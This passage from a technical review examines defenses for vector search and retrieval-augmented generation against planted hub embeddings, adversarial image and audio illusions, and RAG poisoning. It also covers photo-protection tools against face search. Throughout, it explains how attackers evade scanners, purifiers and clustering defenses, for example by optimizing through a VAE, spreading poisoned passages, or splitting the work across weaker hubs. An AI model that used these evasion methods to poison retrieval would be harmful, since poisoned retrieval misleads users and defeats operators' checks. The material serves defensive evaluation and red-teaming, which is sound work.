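The tests give little evidence about which signals help. On Food-101, at a budget of 0.2%, hit counts alone found eight of the ten hubs, adding cluster spread found all ten, and the full set of signals found nine. A difference of one hub could easily be chance. Habler and colleagues also state that a 0.1% budget found every hub in the image collections, which is impossible because that budget covers only five or six items and there were ten hubs.

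The case for the stability signal is even weaker. Habler and colleagues made a second kind of hub by averaging document embeddings, and its hits changed by up to 68% under noise, compared with less than 4% for the optimized hubs. The scanner gives higher scores to stable items, so this instability lowers a hub's score, yet they conclude that the signal catches these hubs. The test also used noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 per coordinate, 15 times the default. In 512 dimensions, that noise is about 3.4 times as long as the query and turns it by about 74 degrees, compared with about 13 degrees at the default.

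### Turning an alert budget into work

A 0.4% alert budget covered 20 items in the tests, but in an index of one million it covers 4,000, which take 133 hours to review at two minutes each. If the index holds ten planted hubs, at least 3,990 of these alerts are false. The HIGH label is worse because it always covers the top 1%, so it flags 10,000 items even when nobody has planted anything. MEDIUM adds another 10,000.

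Habler and colleagues scanned one million web passages from MS MARCO, a search dataset, without planting any hubs. The 99th percentile of the scores was 2.3 and the 99.9th was 5.0. They recommend investigating passages that score above 10. No passage reached that score, so this fixed threshold would have produced no false alarms.

We don't know whether the scan of the million-passage index would have caught a hub. The hub scores of 13 to 17 compared with these percentiles come from the collections of about 5,000 items, and the same hub could score differently in a larger index. With 10,000 queries and 20 results each, a scan returns 200,000 results, so at least 800,000 of the million passages received no hits. The median and the median absolute deviation of the hit counts are then both zero, and the z-score formula divides by zero unless the software sets a minimum for the denominator, which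 then determines the scale of all the scores. The sampling was also much thinner, with one query per 100 passages instead of two per item.

An operator can calibrate the threshold by planting hubs of several strengths in a copy of the index and recording their scores. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which Habler and colleagues also report, doesn't replace this calibration. The AUC is the chance that a random hub outscores a random clean item. At an AUC of 0.995, an average of 0.5% of clean items outscore a hub, which is 25 items in a collection of 5,000 and 5,000 items in a collection of one million.

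### Queries sampled from the documents

A scan counts hits only for the queries it runs, and users' queries may lie in a different part of the space from the stored items. This is a serious problem for text-to-image search because of the modality gap. On ImageBind, a hub at the exact center of the captions would have a similarity of only about 0.03 to an average image (0.014 / 0.468), so it could rank first for most captions but almost never appear in a scan that uses images as queries.

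Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, measured a similar failure with text. They clustered a collection and planted vectors at the cluster centers, adding up to 1% of the database. Their filter used stored documents as queries and removed every vector with more than twice the median number of hits, with the median taken over vectors that had at least one hit. They then repeated the attack with centers computed from public collections of questions. Each table cell shows the share of top-ten results that were planted vectors before and after filtering.

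| Collection | Planted at document centers | Planted at question centers |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0%, 7.1% | 93.4%, 91.9% |
| MS MARCO | 54.9%, 1.5% | 39.0%, 17.4% |
| Natural Questions | 52.9%, 1.6% | 81.5%, 68.1% |

The filter worked well against the first attack but poorly against the second, even though the second attacker had never seen the database or its users' questions. This experiment did not test Cisco's scanner, but the scanner's default queries have the same weakness. An operator should add logged user queries to the defaults, in every modality users search with.

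In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) independently tested Cisco's scanner on 100,000 financial, medical and scientific texts with 24 universal hubs and further hubs aimed at eight subjects. The scanner found every hub at both cutoffs tested, 0.4% and 1%. But about nine tenths of the 5,571 queries were real questions from the same datasets as those the attacker used. The test therefore confirms that counting hits works when the queries are representative, but doesn't show how well the default sampling works.

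### Hubs aimed at one subject

In another test, Habler and colleagues planted ten subject-specific hubs in a collection with 15 harmless universal hubs. The harmless hubs filled all ten places on the review list, so a scan of the whole collection found none of the planted ones. A scan limited to queries about the targeted subject found all ten.

That scan was easier because the subject to check was already known. An operator has to check every subject, and reviewing ten items for each of the 40 subjects in the MS COCO test would produce up to 400 alerts in a collection of 5,008 items. An attacker can also choose a subject that the operator's categories split up or combine with a larger one. If a subject makes up 0.1% of 10,000 sampled queries, the sample contains only ten queries about it, too few to tell a planted item from a popular genuine one.

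Pathak and Sharma found no benefit from scanning each subject separately, either in Cisco's software or in their own detector. In the text encoders they tested, the average query for a subject points in much the same direction as the average for all subjects, so a hub that captured many queries on one subject also captured queries on others. Zhang and colleagues' cluster-based hubs likewise captured many unrelated captions. The exception was COVID-19 research, an isolated subject with only 50 queries, where a hub could escape both the separate scan and the scan across all subjects. Separate scans are therefore most useful for isolated subjects, if the operator collects enough queries about them.

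### Several items sharing the work

An attacker can also divide the searches among several weaker hubs. One adversarial hub on ImageBind captured about 207 times as many captions as the strongest natural hub. About 207 planted images could therefore match its total without any of them capturing more captions than the natural hub, if no two images captured the same caption. Nobody has tested this exact division, but Li and colleagues' attack with thousands of local centers follows the same principle.

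Large numbers of ordinary hubs also weaken the scan. In Habler and colleagues' tests, the main z-score separated hubs from clean items perfectly when hubs made up at most 2% of a collection. At 10%, the AUC was 1.00 for the two image collections but 0.76 for computer code. Habler and colleagues attribute the decline to a shift in the baseline. Crowding may also contribute, since only the top 20 results count for each query and hubs with the same target displace one another.

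An attack on a single question needs even fewer items. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) placed ten documents close to each targeted question, each document too specialized to count as a hub. The documents took all ten places in the results, and the generator repeated the attacker's claim for 88% of the targeted questions. A near-duplicate check caught the documents when they were almost identical, but when the attacker spaced them further apart, they still held 4.5 of the ten places on average against three checks combined.

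Planted hubs that target a narrow subject are hard to distinguish from genuine uploads about that subject because the two look the same in the embedding space. The best classifier that used only the documents and reference queries caught 4.2% of these hubs at a 1% false-positive rate, little better than guessing. A detector that also used the demand for each query caught all of them at the same false-positive rate, but that demand is visible only once people search. Operators should therefore monitor live results as well as scan the index.

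### Other detectors published in 2026

Pathak and Sharma's own detector checks each document before it enters the index, so no new hub is searchable before it has been checked. The detector counts how many of the 5,571 reference queries would return the document in their top ten, and quarantines the document if the count reaches about four. This adds about 3% to the time needed to store a document. The detector flagged 1.2% of random documents, a rate that would flag 12,000 out of a million.

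Many of these false alarms are natural hubs. Among the 1% of documents that appeared in the most result lists, the detector flagged 86%. A natural hub and a planted one can appear in the same number of result lists, so no threshold on that number alone can separate them.

Other defenses examine the results of each search. *GuardRAG* (2026) groups the retrieved documents by similarity and removes suspicious groups. In 862 of 900 test cases, all the poisoned documents fell into one group. In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed an attack against this kind of defense. The attack varies the style of the poisoned passages so that their embeddings spread out. Its largest gains over earlier attacks were against defenses that look for clusters or conflicting claims.

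Evidence on multimodal collections is scarcer. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that clustering the images, clustering the texts and checking image-text similarity all left its attack's retrieval success largely unchanged. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) surveys five detection methods but recommends hybrid retrieval, which combines embeddings with keyword matching, as the main defense. Altering an item only in the embedding space does not improve its keyword ranking. For images, hybrid retrieval requires trustworthy captions or tags.

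### What to do with a flagged item

Deleting every flagged item would remove many of the most useful documents in the index. An operator can instead quarantine the item, keeping the file and its stored vector as evidence, and then investigate:

1. Read the queries that returned it. A glossary may answer hundreds of different questions, but a photograph of a car has no reason to appear for recipes.
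2. Embed the file again and compare the result with the stored vector. Li and colleagues' attacker inserts vectors directly and can attach any text to them, so reading the text may reveal nothing. A large difference between the vectors exposes this attack, but not an altered image, which really does produce its suspicious embedding.
3. Embed an image with an unrelated encoder and repeat the count. Adversarial hubs rarely transferred between unrelated encoders, so a sharp fall in hits is a reason for suspicion, though some natural hubs may also lose their position.
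4. Search the content for hidden instructions. Chang and colleagues recommend scanning every flagged document for malicious content.
5. Check who supplied the item and what else they uploaded. This is the best way to find other items that share the work.

Checking provenance can't replace the scan. Pathak and Sharma calculate that rejecting every untrusted source would keep false alarms to 1% only if the operator already trusted 99% of genuine sources.

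If the evidence is still unclear, the operator can leave the item searchable but subtract a penalty from its similarity scores, as Habler and colleagues suggest. In a RAG system, it is safer to keep the item away from the generator until someone has decided. After removing a confirmed hub, the operator should rescan the index, because a strong hub takes places in the result lists that weaker ones would otherwise fill. The operator can put genuine hubs on an approved list so that they don't use up the next alert budget. Each approval should apply to one exact file and vector, or an attacker could replace an approved document with a planted one.

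## Checking and cleaning inputs before they are embedded

A scan can find a planted item only after the system has stored it. Before then, an operator can clean the file to remove the perturbation, or reject it if its embedding changes unusually when the file is slightly altered. Neither requires retraining the encoder. Ordinary image transformations take the least computation, and rebuilding the whole picture with a generative model takes the most.

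### JPEG compression

JPEG splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each block as a sum of patterns, from smooth to finely striped. It divides the strength of each pattern by a preset number, usually larger for the fine patterns, and rounds the result. If a fine pattern has a strength of 20 and the preset number is 50, the result is 0.4, which rounds to 0, and the pattern disappears. Much of an ordinary perturbation consists of weak, fine patterns like this one.

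Rounding also blocks an ordinary gradient attack because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, like that of the sign function in hashing. An attacker can replace round(z) with a smooth substitute during optimization, such as round(z) + (z − round(z))³. At z = 0.4, the substitute has a gradient of 0.48, so the optimizer can strengthen the pattern until it survives rounding.

Zhang and colleagues used a differentiable approximation of JPEG to make resistant illusions. All illusions in this table have a budget of 16/255 and 200 iterations. Each cell gives the zero-shot classification success rate and the average similarity to the attacker's label.

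| Image given to the encoder | ImageBind | AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary illusion | 100%, 0.77 | 100%, 0.50 |
| Ordinary illusion after JPEG | 5%, 0.17 | 27%, 0.07 |
| JPEG-resistant illusion | 72%, 0.36 | 98%, 0.23 |
| JPEG-resistant illusion after JPEG | 88%, 0.40 | 94%, 0.21 |

The resistant illusions usually work with or without compression, so the attacker doesn't need to know whether the defense is active. But they are much weaker than ordinary illusions. On ImageBind, their similarity of 0.40 is 0.11 above the organic alignment, while ordinary illusions are 0.48 above it. If both sets of similarities are roughly normally distributed, a resistant illusion would still outrank a random true match about nine times in ten. Resistant illusions might be less effective against an image generator, since query-based illusions with a similarity of 0.37 steered BindDiffusion only 38% of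 the time.

In the AudioCLIP column, ordinary illusions had almost the same average similarity to their targets after compression as unaltered images (0.067), yet 27% of the illusions still succeeded. A tester should therefore record success rates as well as similarities.

### Comparing an image with altered copies of itself

A perturbation depends on exact pixel values and positions, while the subject of a photograph survives a flip or a slight blur. An operator can therefore embed an image x, embed n altered copies Tᵢ(x), and measure how well they agree:

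c(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(f(x), f(Tᵢ(x)))

A low score suggests that the alterations destroyed something the original embedding depended on. Zhang and colleagues measured the agreement for six transformations on ImageBind. The last column is an estimate, based on their averages and standard deviations, of the share of JPEG-resistant illusions that would pass a threshold set to reject 5% of clean images. It assumes normal distributions.

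| Transformation | Clean image | Ordinary illusion | JPEG-resistant illusion | Resistant illusions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.878 | 0.226 | 0.730 | 15% |
| Gaussian blur | 0.749 | 0.211 | 0.645 | 69% |
| Random affine (shift, turn or scale) | 0.870 | 0.256 | 0.743 | 38% |
| Color changes | 0.890 | 0.499 | 0.825 | 69% |
| Horizontal flip | 0.971 | 0.401 | 0.867 | 38% |
| Random perspective | 0.938 | 0.644 | 0.874 | 63% |
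| Average | 0.883 | 0.373 | 0.781 | 56% |

The check separates ordinary illusions from clean images well. Illusions that resist compression pass more often because their perturbations have to be coarser, and coarser patterns also survive most other small changes.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the resistant illusions defeat the check because their scores overlap with those of clean images. That seems too strong for the JPEG comparison, which by this rough estimate would still catch about 85% of them. But the attacker had optimized these illusions only to survive JPEG, not to pass the check. A full adaptive attack would maximize the average similarity to the target over the image and all its altered copies. If they are all close enough to the target, they are also close to each other, and the check would not flag the image.

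*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports a similar failure against a targeted attack that uses CLIP as its surrogate. The attack's altered images were indistinguishable from clean ones under all six transformations tested.

How the software applies a transformation also matters. Under random perspective, the scores of ordinary illusions had a standard deviation of 0.38, several times that of most other transformations. The software may have left about half of the images unchanged, which would explain the spread because an unchanged copy always scores 1. Some image libraries do this by default, so a tester should check that every copy differs from the original.

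### How transformations affect ordinary searches

Embedding a transformed image makes search less accurate, whereas using the transformation only as a check leaves the stored embedding unchanged. In their paper on hubs, Zhang and colleagues report that common transformations reduced R@1 for genuine images on MS COCO by an average of 14.1% across their encoders. They don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative loss. An average loss would lower ImageBind's R@1 from 48.4% to 34.3% if the figure is in percentage points, or to 41.6% if it is relative.

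The transformations only partly protected against hubs. When Zhang and colleagues included them in the optimization, the adversarial hubs still had an R@1 of 24.6% on ImageBind, compared with 85.1% for ordinary adversarial hubs without a defense. The 24.6% corresponds to about 6,150 of the 25,000 captions, 60 times as many as the strongest natural hub captured. It is a first result that other attacks may exceed, since they leave a detailed study of such defenses to future work.

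Some transformations change a clean image's embedding less than others. Akbarian and colleagues found that ImageBind embeddings of transformed clean images had a cosine similarity to the original embedding of 0.90 after a flip, 0.85 after JPEG compression and 0.77 after blurring. An operator should measure R@k for each transformation before choosing one.

### Purifying an image with a generative model

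Purification aims to remove the perturbation without losing as much of the picture. Akbarian and colleagues tested three kinds of pretrained generative model on the released ImageBind illusions, without fine-tuning them:

- An autoencoder compresses the picture into a short code and rebuilds it from the code, which discards fine detail.
- A variational autoencoder (VAE) draws the code from a probability distribution, so each pass produces a slightly different picture.
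- A diffusion model adds noise and then removes it step by step, which also gives varying results.

Because of this variation, the system can decide by vote. It purifies an image ten times, embeds each version, and has BindDiffusion generate a picture from each embedding. A separate classifier labels the ten pictures, and the system returns the most frequent label.

The percentages in the table are how often the top-ranked label was the true one or the attacker's. The cosines are between the embeddings of the purified image and the unpurified clean image.

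| Purifier | Clean image, true label | Illusion, true label | Illusion, attacker's label | Cosine, clean image | Cosine, illusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 0% | 62% | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Autoencoder | 18% | 18% | 0% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Diffusion model | 39% | 25% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| VAE | 43% | 22% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Diffusion model, ten samples | 45% | 34% | 0% | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| VAE, ten samples | 46% | 43% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.82 |

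Every purifier removed the attacker's label. With ten VAE samples, illusions led to their true label 43% of the time, about as often as clean images did without the defense (42%). The original illusion test had 100 images, and with a sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 43% is about 34% to 53%.

Purification raised the illusion's cosine similarity to the clean image's own embedding from 0.11 to 0.82, although the paper's introduction presents this as similarity to the correct text label. True image-text pairs on ImageBind average 0.29, so the purified illusion's similarity to its correct text label is probably nearer 0.24 (0.82 × 0.29), if the rest of the embedding is unrelated to the label. Its similarity to the attacker's label, which is measured between image and text, fell from 0.72 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an unaltered image.

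JPEG also reduced that similarity to 0.12, so it removed as much of the illusion as the VAE did. The VAE's advantage in this test is that it changes clean images less.

Voting accounted for most of the recovered true labels. With a single version of each illusion, the VAE recovered 22%, JPEG 25% and a random affine transformation 32%. Voting helps even when most samples are wrong. If three generated pictures show a tiger and the other seven each show something different, the vote gives "tiger". Akbarian and colleagues compared ten VAE samples with one affine copy, so they didn't show that a generative model is better than ten simple random transformations. The comparison with undefended clean images has the same problem, because those had only one generated picture each.

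### Testing an attack through the purifier

Akbarian and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that included the VAE in the optimization loop, although their related-work section says that the attacker cannot optimize through the purifier. They allowed 3,000 iterations and counted an attack as successful if the similarity to the target reached 0.8. Every attack failed, and similarity mostly stayed below 0.19, whereas attacks without the VAE generally reached 0.8 in fewer than 1,000 iterations.

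The threshold of 0.8 is stricter than necessary, since undefended attacks first produced the intended picture at an average similarity of 0.52. But this doesn't explain the failures, because 0.19 is low even for classification. The researchers attribute the failures to the VAE disrupting the flow of gradients. If that is the cause, a better optimizer may defeat the defense, because a VAE, unlike rounding, is differentiable, and an attacker should be able to compute useful gradients through it. The researchers also note that MagNet, an earlier defense based on autoencoders, failed against adaptive attacks.

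They report no adaptive attack through the diffusion model or against the ten-sample vote. The results therefore show only that purification removes illusions made without knowledge of it, and that one attack through the VAE failed. A stronger attack might still succeed.

A stronger test maximizes the average similarity over M random passes through the purifier G:

(1/M) Σₘ cos(f(G(x + δ, nₘ)), g(y)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

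where nₘ is the random noise in pass m. On one's own system, the test has six steps:

1. Fix the noise and attack a single pass. If the similarity hardly rises, check the gradients and the step size before drawing any conclusion.
2. Draw new noise at every iteration and average the gradients over several passes, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one particular draw.
3. For a diffusion model, compute gradients through the denoising steps. If that takes too much memory, run the purifier normally but treat it as if it returned its input unchanged when computing the gradient.
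4. Repeat the attack with larger and larger budgets. With no limit, an attacker could simply submit a real picture of the target, so an attack that fails even then is broken.
5. Run a random search that needs no gradients. If it does better than the gradient attack, the gradients are misleading.
6. Evaluate the altered images on the complete defense with fresh noise, and report both the success rate and the similarity at each budget.

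The vote needs to be measured separately because it magnifies whichever label is most common. If 30% of purified samples lead to the attacker's label, that label gets at least six votes out of ten only 5% of the time. If a stronger attack raises the share to 70%, it gets at least six votes 85% of the time.

### Why an index can't use the vote directly

Voting across samples works when each sample gives a discrete answer, such as a class label. A search index must store a vector before anyone enters a query, so it has no labels to count. Even for generated text, Akbarian and colleagues found that using more samples brought no significant improvement.

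Averaging the ten embeddings instead of taking a vote keeps the influence of a minority that the vote would discard. If seven purified versions have a similarity of 0.1 to the attacker's text and three still have 0.9, the average vector has a similarity of (7 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.34, which is higher than a typical true match on ImageBind. Rescaling the average to length 1 can only raise this value.

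An operator could instead store the version whose embedding is closest to the other nine, which in this example would normally be one of the seven clean versions. Storing all ten would take ten times the space and give each item ten chances to rank. Nobody appears to have tested these options against adaptive attacks.

One purification pass may be enough for the illusions tested so far. Ten samples raised the share of generated pictures that were correct from 22% to 43%, but the cosine with the clean embedding stayed at 0.82. Akbarian and colleagues did not measure search results, so an operator has to purify and re-embed a copy of the gallery, then measure R@k for genuine items and for planted hubs.

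### Choosing the amount of noise for each image

Most diffusion purifiers add the same amount of noise to every image. Too little leaves part of the perturbation, and too much destroys the picture. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, introduced DiffCAP, which chooses the amount separately for each image:

1. Add a small amount of noise and embed the result.
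2. Compare this embedding with the one from the previous step.
3. Continue until the cosine between two successive embeddings reaches a threshold.
4. Remove the noise with a diffusion model and pass on the cleaned image.

The noisy image is √α · x + √(1 − α) · n, where n is standard Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 toward 0. With pixel values from −1 to 1, the usual scale for diffusion models, α = 0.9 gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. A perturbation of 16/255 of the pixel range becomes at most 0.12 on this scale, so the noise largely hides it while the main shapes remain visible.

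To set DiffCAP's threshold, Fu and colleagues add noise to pairs of clean and attacked images until the similarities between successive embeddings follow the same distribution in both groups. They report that DiffCAP outperforms earlier defenses on captioning and question answering and is competitive on classification. It returns a single image, so it suits an index better than voting does.

Fu and colleagues also prove that an attacked image regains its original label once enough noise is added. However, the proof assumes that the clean image keeps this label at every noise level, including the last, where almost nothing of the picture remains. The proof also applies only to the label of the noisy image, not to the embedding of the cleaned one.

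An adaptive attacker could exploit DiffCAP's stopping rule. If an illusion's embedding is already stable under slight noise, DiffCAP could stop after one step and leave most of the perturbation in place. JPEG-resistant illusions suggest that attackers can achieve this stability. A tester should add noise while optimizing the attack and record where DiffCAP stops. Requiring a minimum amount of noise would prevent a very early stop but would somewhat degrade clean images.

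### Correcting or rejecting an embedding with CLIP

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) corrects the embedding rather than the image. It flips or rotates the image in five ways and measures how each copy's embedding shifts from the original's. The shifts mostly point in the same direction if the image has been attacked, because each copy loses part of the same perturbation, but they scatter if the image is clean. If the shifts' average cosine with the mean shift exceeds 0.85, the method moves the original embedding by seven times the mean shift. This produces a single vector that an index can store.

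The paper's formula defines each shift as the original minus the copy, then adds the mean shift to the embedding. Taken literally, this moves the embedding away from the copies, so the sign is worth checking before use.

With *ATAC*, CLIP classified 80.9% of attacked images correctly, averaged over 13 datasets. Surprisingly, this is higher than its 62.6% accuracy on clean images without a defense. On Country211, where the task is to name the country in which a photograph was taken, the rates were 65.6% and 15.3%. The perturbation itself probably reveals the answer, since an attack could hardly make a country easier to recognize otherwise. Untargeted attacks can reveal it because they push the embedding away from the correct label, so reversing the push moves the embedding toward that label.

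Su and Balogh acknowledge that their method exploits a flaw in untargeted attacks, but report that it still outperforms other defenses when they remove the flaw. They claim only "nontrivial" robustness against adaptive attacks. An adversarial illusion pushes an input's embedding toward the attacker's chosen concept, and that shift may not reveal the input's true concept, so a tester should try the method on illusions before relying on it.

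Other methods use CLIP only to flag suspicious images. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) compares an image's CLIP embedding with a fixed set of prompts and needs no access to the model under attack. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) keeps CLIP frozen and trains a small adapter and prompt vectors to separate clean face images from adversarial ones.

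These detectors are riskier in a search system that also uses CLIP. An illusion lets the attacker control the embedding that the detector examines, so the attack can include the detector's score in its loss. A detector with an unrelated encoder would at least force the attacker to fool two models at once.

### Running cost

The first four rows of this table come from Su and Balogh, who timed 1,000 images on one GPU. The last two come from Akbarian and colleagues and cover only the purifier. The hardware may differ, so comparisons between the two groups are rough.

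| Method | Time per image | Time for a million images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without a defense | 0.004 seconds | 1 hour |
| ATAC | 0.018 seconds | 5 hours |
| TTC | 0.021 seconds | 6 hours |
| R-TPT | 0.92 seconds | 255 hours |
| Diffusion model | 0.11 seconds | 31 hours |
| VAE | 0.30 seconds | 83 hours |

TTC adds a second perturbation that pushes the embedding away from where the attack put it. R-TPT adjusts the text prompts for each image and combines predictions from many copies of that image, so it is designed for classification rather than for building an index.

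The two purifier timings conflict with the paper's operation counts, which are 3.57 trillion for the VAE and 33.9 trillion for the diffusion model. The diffusion model's time also has a standard deviation of 0.18 seconds, which is larger than its average. An operator should time both models on their own hardware.

Akbarian and colleagues call the added time negligible because their pipeline takes 18.28 seconds per image. Much of that time goes to generating and classifying pictures, which a search index doesn't do. The vote also runs the embedding, generation and classification steps ten times, so its total running time is closer to ten times the pipeline's than to the 2% they report for one purification.

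Purifying every upload once, when it arrives, is safer than purifying only the images that fail a quick check. Selective purification could save time, but any illusion that passes the check also avoids purification. User queries need their own time limit, because a delay of 0.3 seconds matters more for a query than for an upload.

### Cleaning audio

Audio defenses follow the same two approaches. *De-AntiFake* (2025) distinguishes transformations, such as filtering, compression and smoothing, from methods that reconstruct the recording with a generative model. It also warns that most audio purifiers are designed for classification and so tend to preserve only coarse features, which distorts the embeddings in voice-cloning models. The same could happen in a shared embedding space, since a recording can keep its class but lose the details that match it to a particular caption.

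In *Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses in Speaker Embedding based Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech System* (2024), diffusion purification lowered the attack success rates on one model from 99.53% and 100% to 0.39% and 2.34%. But as the number of diffusion steps increased, the similarity between normal speech and its own speaker fell rapidly. The researchers therefore placed a detector in front of the purifier. It recognized every adversarial sample of the types it was trained on, but the researchers had not yet tested it on unfamiliar attacks.

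Later work also tries to limit the damage that purification does to recordings. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) uses a single diffusion step by default because fewer steps degrade the recording less. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses a detector to set the purification strength for each recording. According to this paper, purifiers for speech recognition are designed to recover intelligible words, whereas deepfake detectors rely on subtle traces of synthesis.

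All four works are about speech, so they are weak evidence about an encoder that matches barking or rain to text. A purifier trained on speech might remove such sounds as noise. Akbarian and colleagues describe their method as scalable across modalities but tested it only on images. An operator should start with a purifier trained on sounds like those in the gallery, then measure R@k for genuine recordings at several purification strengths.

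The test should also start from a file that a user can upload. The published illusions for ImageBind alter the spectrogram directly, but many altered spectrograms don't correspond exactly to any recording. If the system accepts only audio files, converting the altered spectrogram to sound and back may remove part of the perturbation before any defense is applied. A tester should therefore optimize the waveform itself, computing gradients through the spectrogram step, so that the purifier's measured effect doesn't include what the conversion removed.

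## Protecting photographs from reverse image search and face search

The owner of a photograph can add a protective perturbation to keep a search system from matching the picture. The optimization resembles the one for an illusion, but here purifiers and robust encoders work against the owner. The owner has an easier target than an attacker, because almost any wrong position in the embedding space is enough. However, the owner has to publish the picture first, and the search system's operator can then process it again with every model that appears later.

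### Which embedding has to move

Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a survey of tools against face recognition, distinguish query images, reference images (the indexed photos) and training images. A perturbation has a different task in each case:

| Photo altered | What has to move | Away from |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The query's embedding | The person's photos in the index |
| Indexed photo | The stored embedding | The embeddings of unaltered photos that others may search with |
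| Training photo | The region that the recognizer learns to link with the person's name | The region where the person's unaltered photos lie |

Most protection tools alter the indexed photos because people rarely control the query, which may be a stranger's unaltered snapshot. Tolias and colleagues note that search providers store and analyze the pictures they receive, so altering a query helps when people submit pictures themselves. Wenger and colleagues add that face recognition operators sometimes put queries into the reference database, where they become indexed photos.

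Altering photos to disrupt training protects people only if the operator trains on those photos. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) lowered a recognizer's accuracy on protected people to 8% with a perturbation budget of 8/255. However, many operators license a pretrained encoder and use it only to embed their reference photos. A perturbation affects such a system only if it changes the photo's own embedding.

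These tools assume a search engine that covers a large population. They offer little protection against someone who wants to identify one particular person and can hire an investigator. They also leave the face recognizable to human viewers. *FoggySight* (2020), which addresses face-lookup services, recommends stronger methods for people who must also hide their identity from human viewers.

### Fawkes and LowKey

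Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, introduced a tool that moves a person's photo x toward a photo t of someone else. It solves

minimize ‖f(x + δ) − f(t)‖, with DSSIM(x, x + δ) ≤ 0.007

where f is the encoder and DSSIM (structural dissimilarity) estimates how visible the change is. Fawkes picks the other person for having a face far from the user's in the embedding space. The search engine need not know that person, because t only serves as a landmark that leads the embedding far away from its starting point.

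The researchers tested Fawkes on three commercial services with photos of one member of the team. They uploaded 50 altered photos and then searched with 32 unaltered ones. With an ordinary surrogate encoder, the protection rate was 100% on Microsoft Azure, 34% on Amazon Rekognition and 0% on Face++. With a surrogate first trained to resist perturbations, it was 100% on all three. After a perfect score on only 32 photos, the true recognition rate could still be about 11%, and one person's face may be easier to protect than another's.

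Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, included more of the search pipeline in the optimization. For a photo x and its altered version x′, LowKey solves

maximize (1/2n) Σᵢ [ ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(x′))‖² + ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(G(x′)))‖² ] − α · LPIPS(x, x′)

The function A finds the face, aligns it and resizes it to 112 by 112 pixels. G blurs the picture, and LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to a person. The sum runs over four face encoders. The blurred term helps the perturbation keep working after the picture is smoothed.

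The researchers put altered photos of 100 people into a database of celebrities and searched with unaltered ones. In a smaller test, they used full-size photos of ten people. Each cell shows how often the service found the right person:

| Service and measure | Unaltered | Fawkes | LowKey | Full-size, unaltered | Full-size, LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, top match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% | 89.0% | 11.0% |
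| Amazon, top 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% | 98.5% | 32.5% |
| Microsoft, top match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% | 86.0% | 0.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, LowKey reduces the accuracy of both services to below 1%. That is true of the top match in the main test, but not of full-size photos on Amazon's service or of a list of 50 candidates, which a police force might use.

The two papers disagree sharply about Fawkes. This may be partly because Shan and colleagues counted any Amazon score below a threshold as protection, whereas a ranking returns the nearest person no matter how low the score is. The public version of Fawkes may also have been weaker than the one in the paper. A later study, discussed below, found that the 2020 release raised the error rate substantially only for the encoder that Fawkes used as its surrogate.

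### Masks that a person can reuse

Fawkes and LowKey optimize each photo separately, which took an average of 54 and 32 seconds per photo, respectively, when Cherepanova and colleagues timed them. Two later methods, OPOM (2022) and Chameleon (2024), instead compute one mask per person and add it to all of that person's photos. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Protego* that existing methods, including these masks, place a person's altered photos far from the unaltered ones but close to each other. Someone who downloads one altered photo and uses it as a query therefore finds the rest.

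Protego also uses one mask per person, but its loss pushes the altered photos apart. For a small batch of photos xᵢ with altered versions x̃ᵢ, it minimizes

L = −log det G + average of cos(f(xᵢ), f(x̃ᵢ)), where Gᵢⱼ = f(x̃ᵢ) · f(x̃ⱼ)

averaged over several encoders, with a penalty for visible change. The second term separates each altered photo from its original, and the determinant measures how widely the altered photos spread. For two embeddings of length 1 with cosine c, it equals 1 − c². This is 0.19 at a cosine of 0.9 and 1 when the embeddings are at right angles, so the loss rewards a mask that makes two photos of the same face look unrelated to the encoder.

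The mask is a flat texture that the software bends to fit the pose and expression in each photo. Its perturbation budget is 0.063, or about 16/255. Once the mask is made, protecting a photo takes 93 milliseconds on a fast GPU, which makes protecting video practical.

Wang and colleagues tested the masks on 20 people from each of two celebrity datasets, with an encoder they had not used to compute the masks. They defined recall as the share of a person's K indexed photos that appear in the top K results.

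| Which photos carry the mask | FaceScrub | LFW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 70.1% |
| Only the queries or only the indexed photos | at most 1.1% | at most 2.2% |
| Both | 18.1% | 20.0% |

Without the determinant term, recall on FaceScrub rose to 78.5% when both sides carried the mask. This is worse than no protection, because the encoder can use the shared mask as a feature to match the photos.

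A person can still be easy to find when recall is low, because someone who wants a name may need only one correct match. One test subject had 92 indexed photos. At the average recall of 18.1%, about 17 of the top 92 results would show that person, and at 1.05% about one would.

The masks also worked on some encoders outside the collection used to develop them. With both sides protected, recall fell from 98% to 34% on MagFace and from 82% to 20% on FaceNet. Both encoders are several years older than Protego, so the test does not measure transfer to models released after it.

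### Searching for copies and for similar pictures

Reverse image search covers more than faces. Some systems search for copies of the same picture and others for pictures of similar things, and each kind poses a different problem for the photograph's owner.

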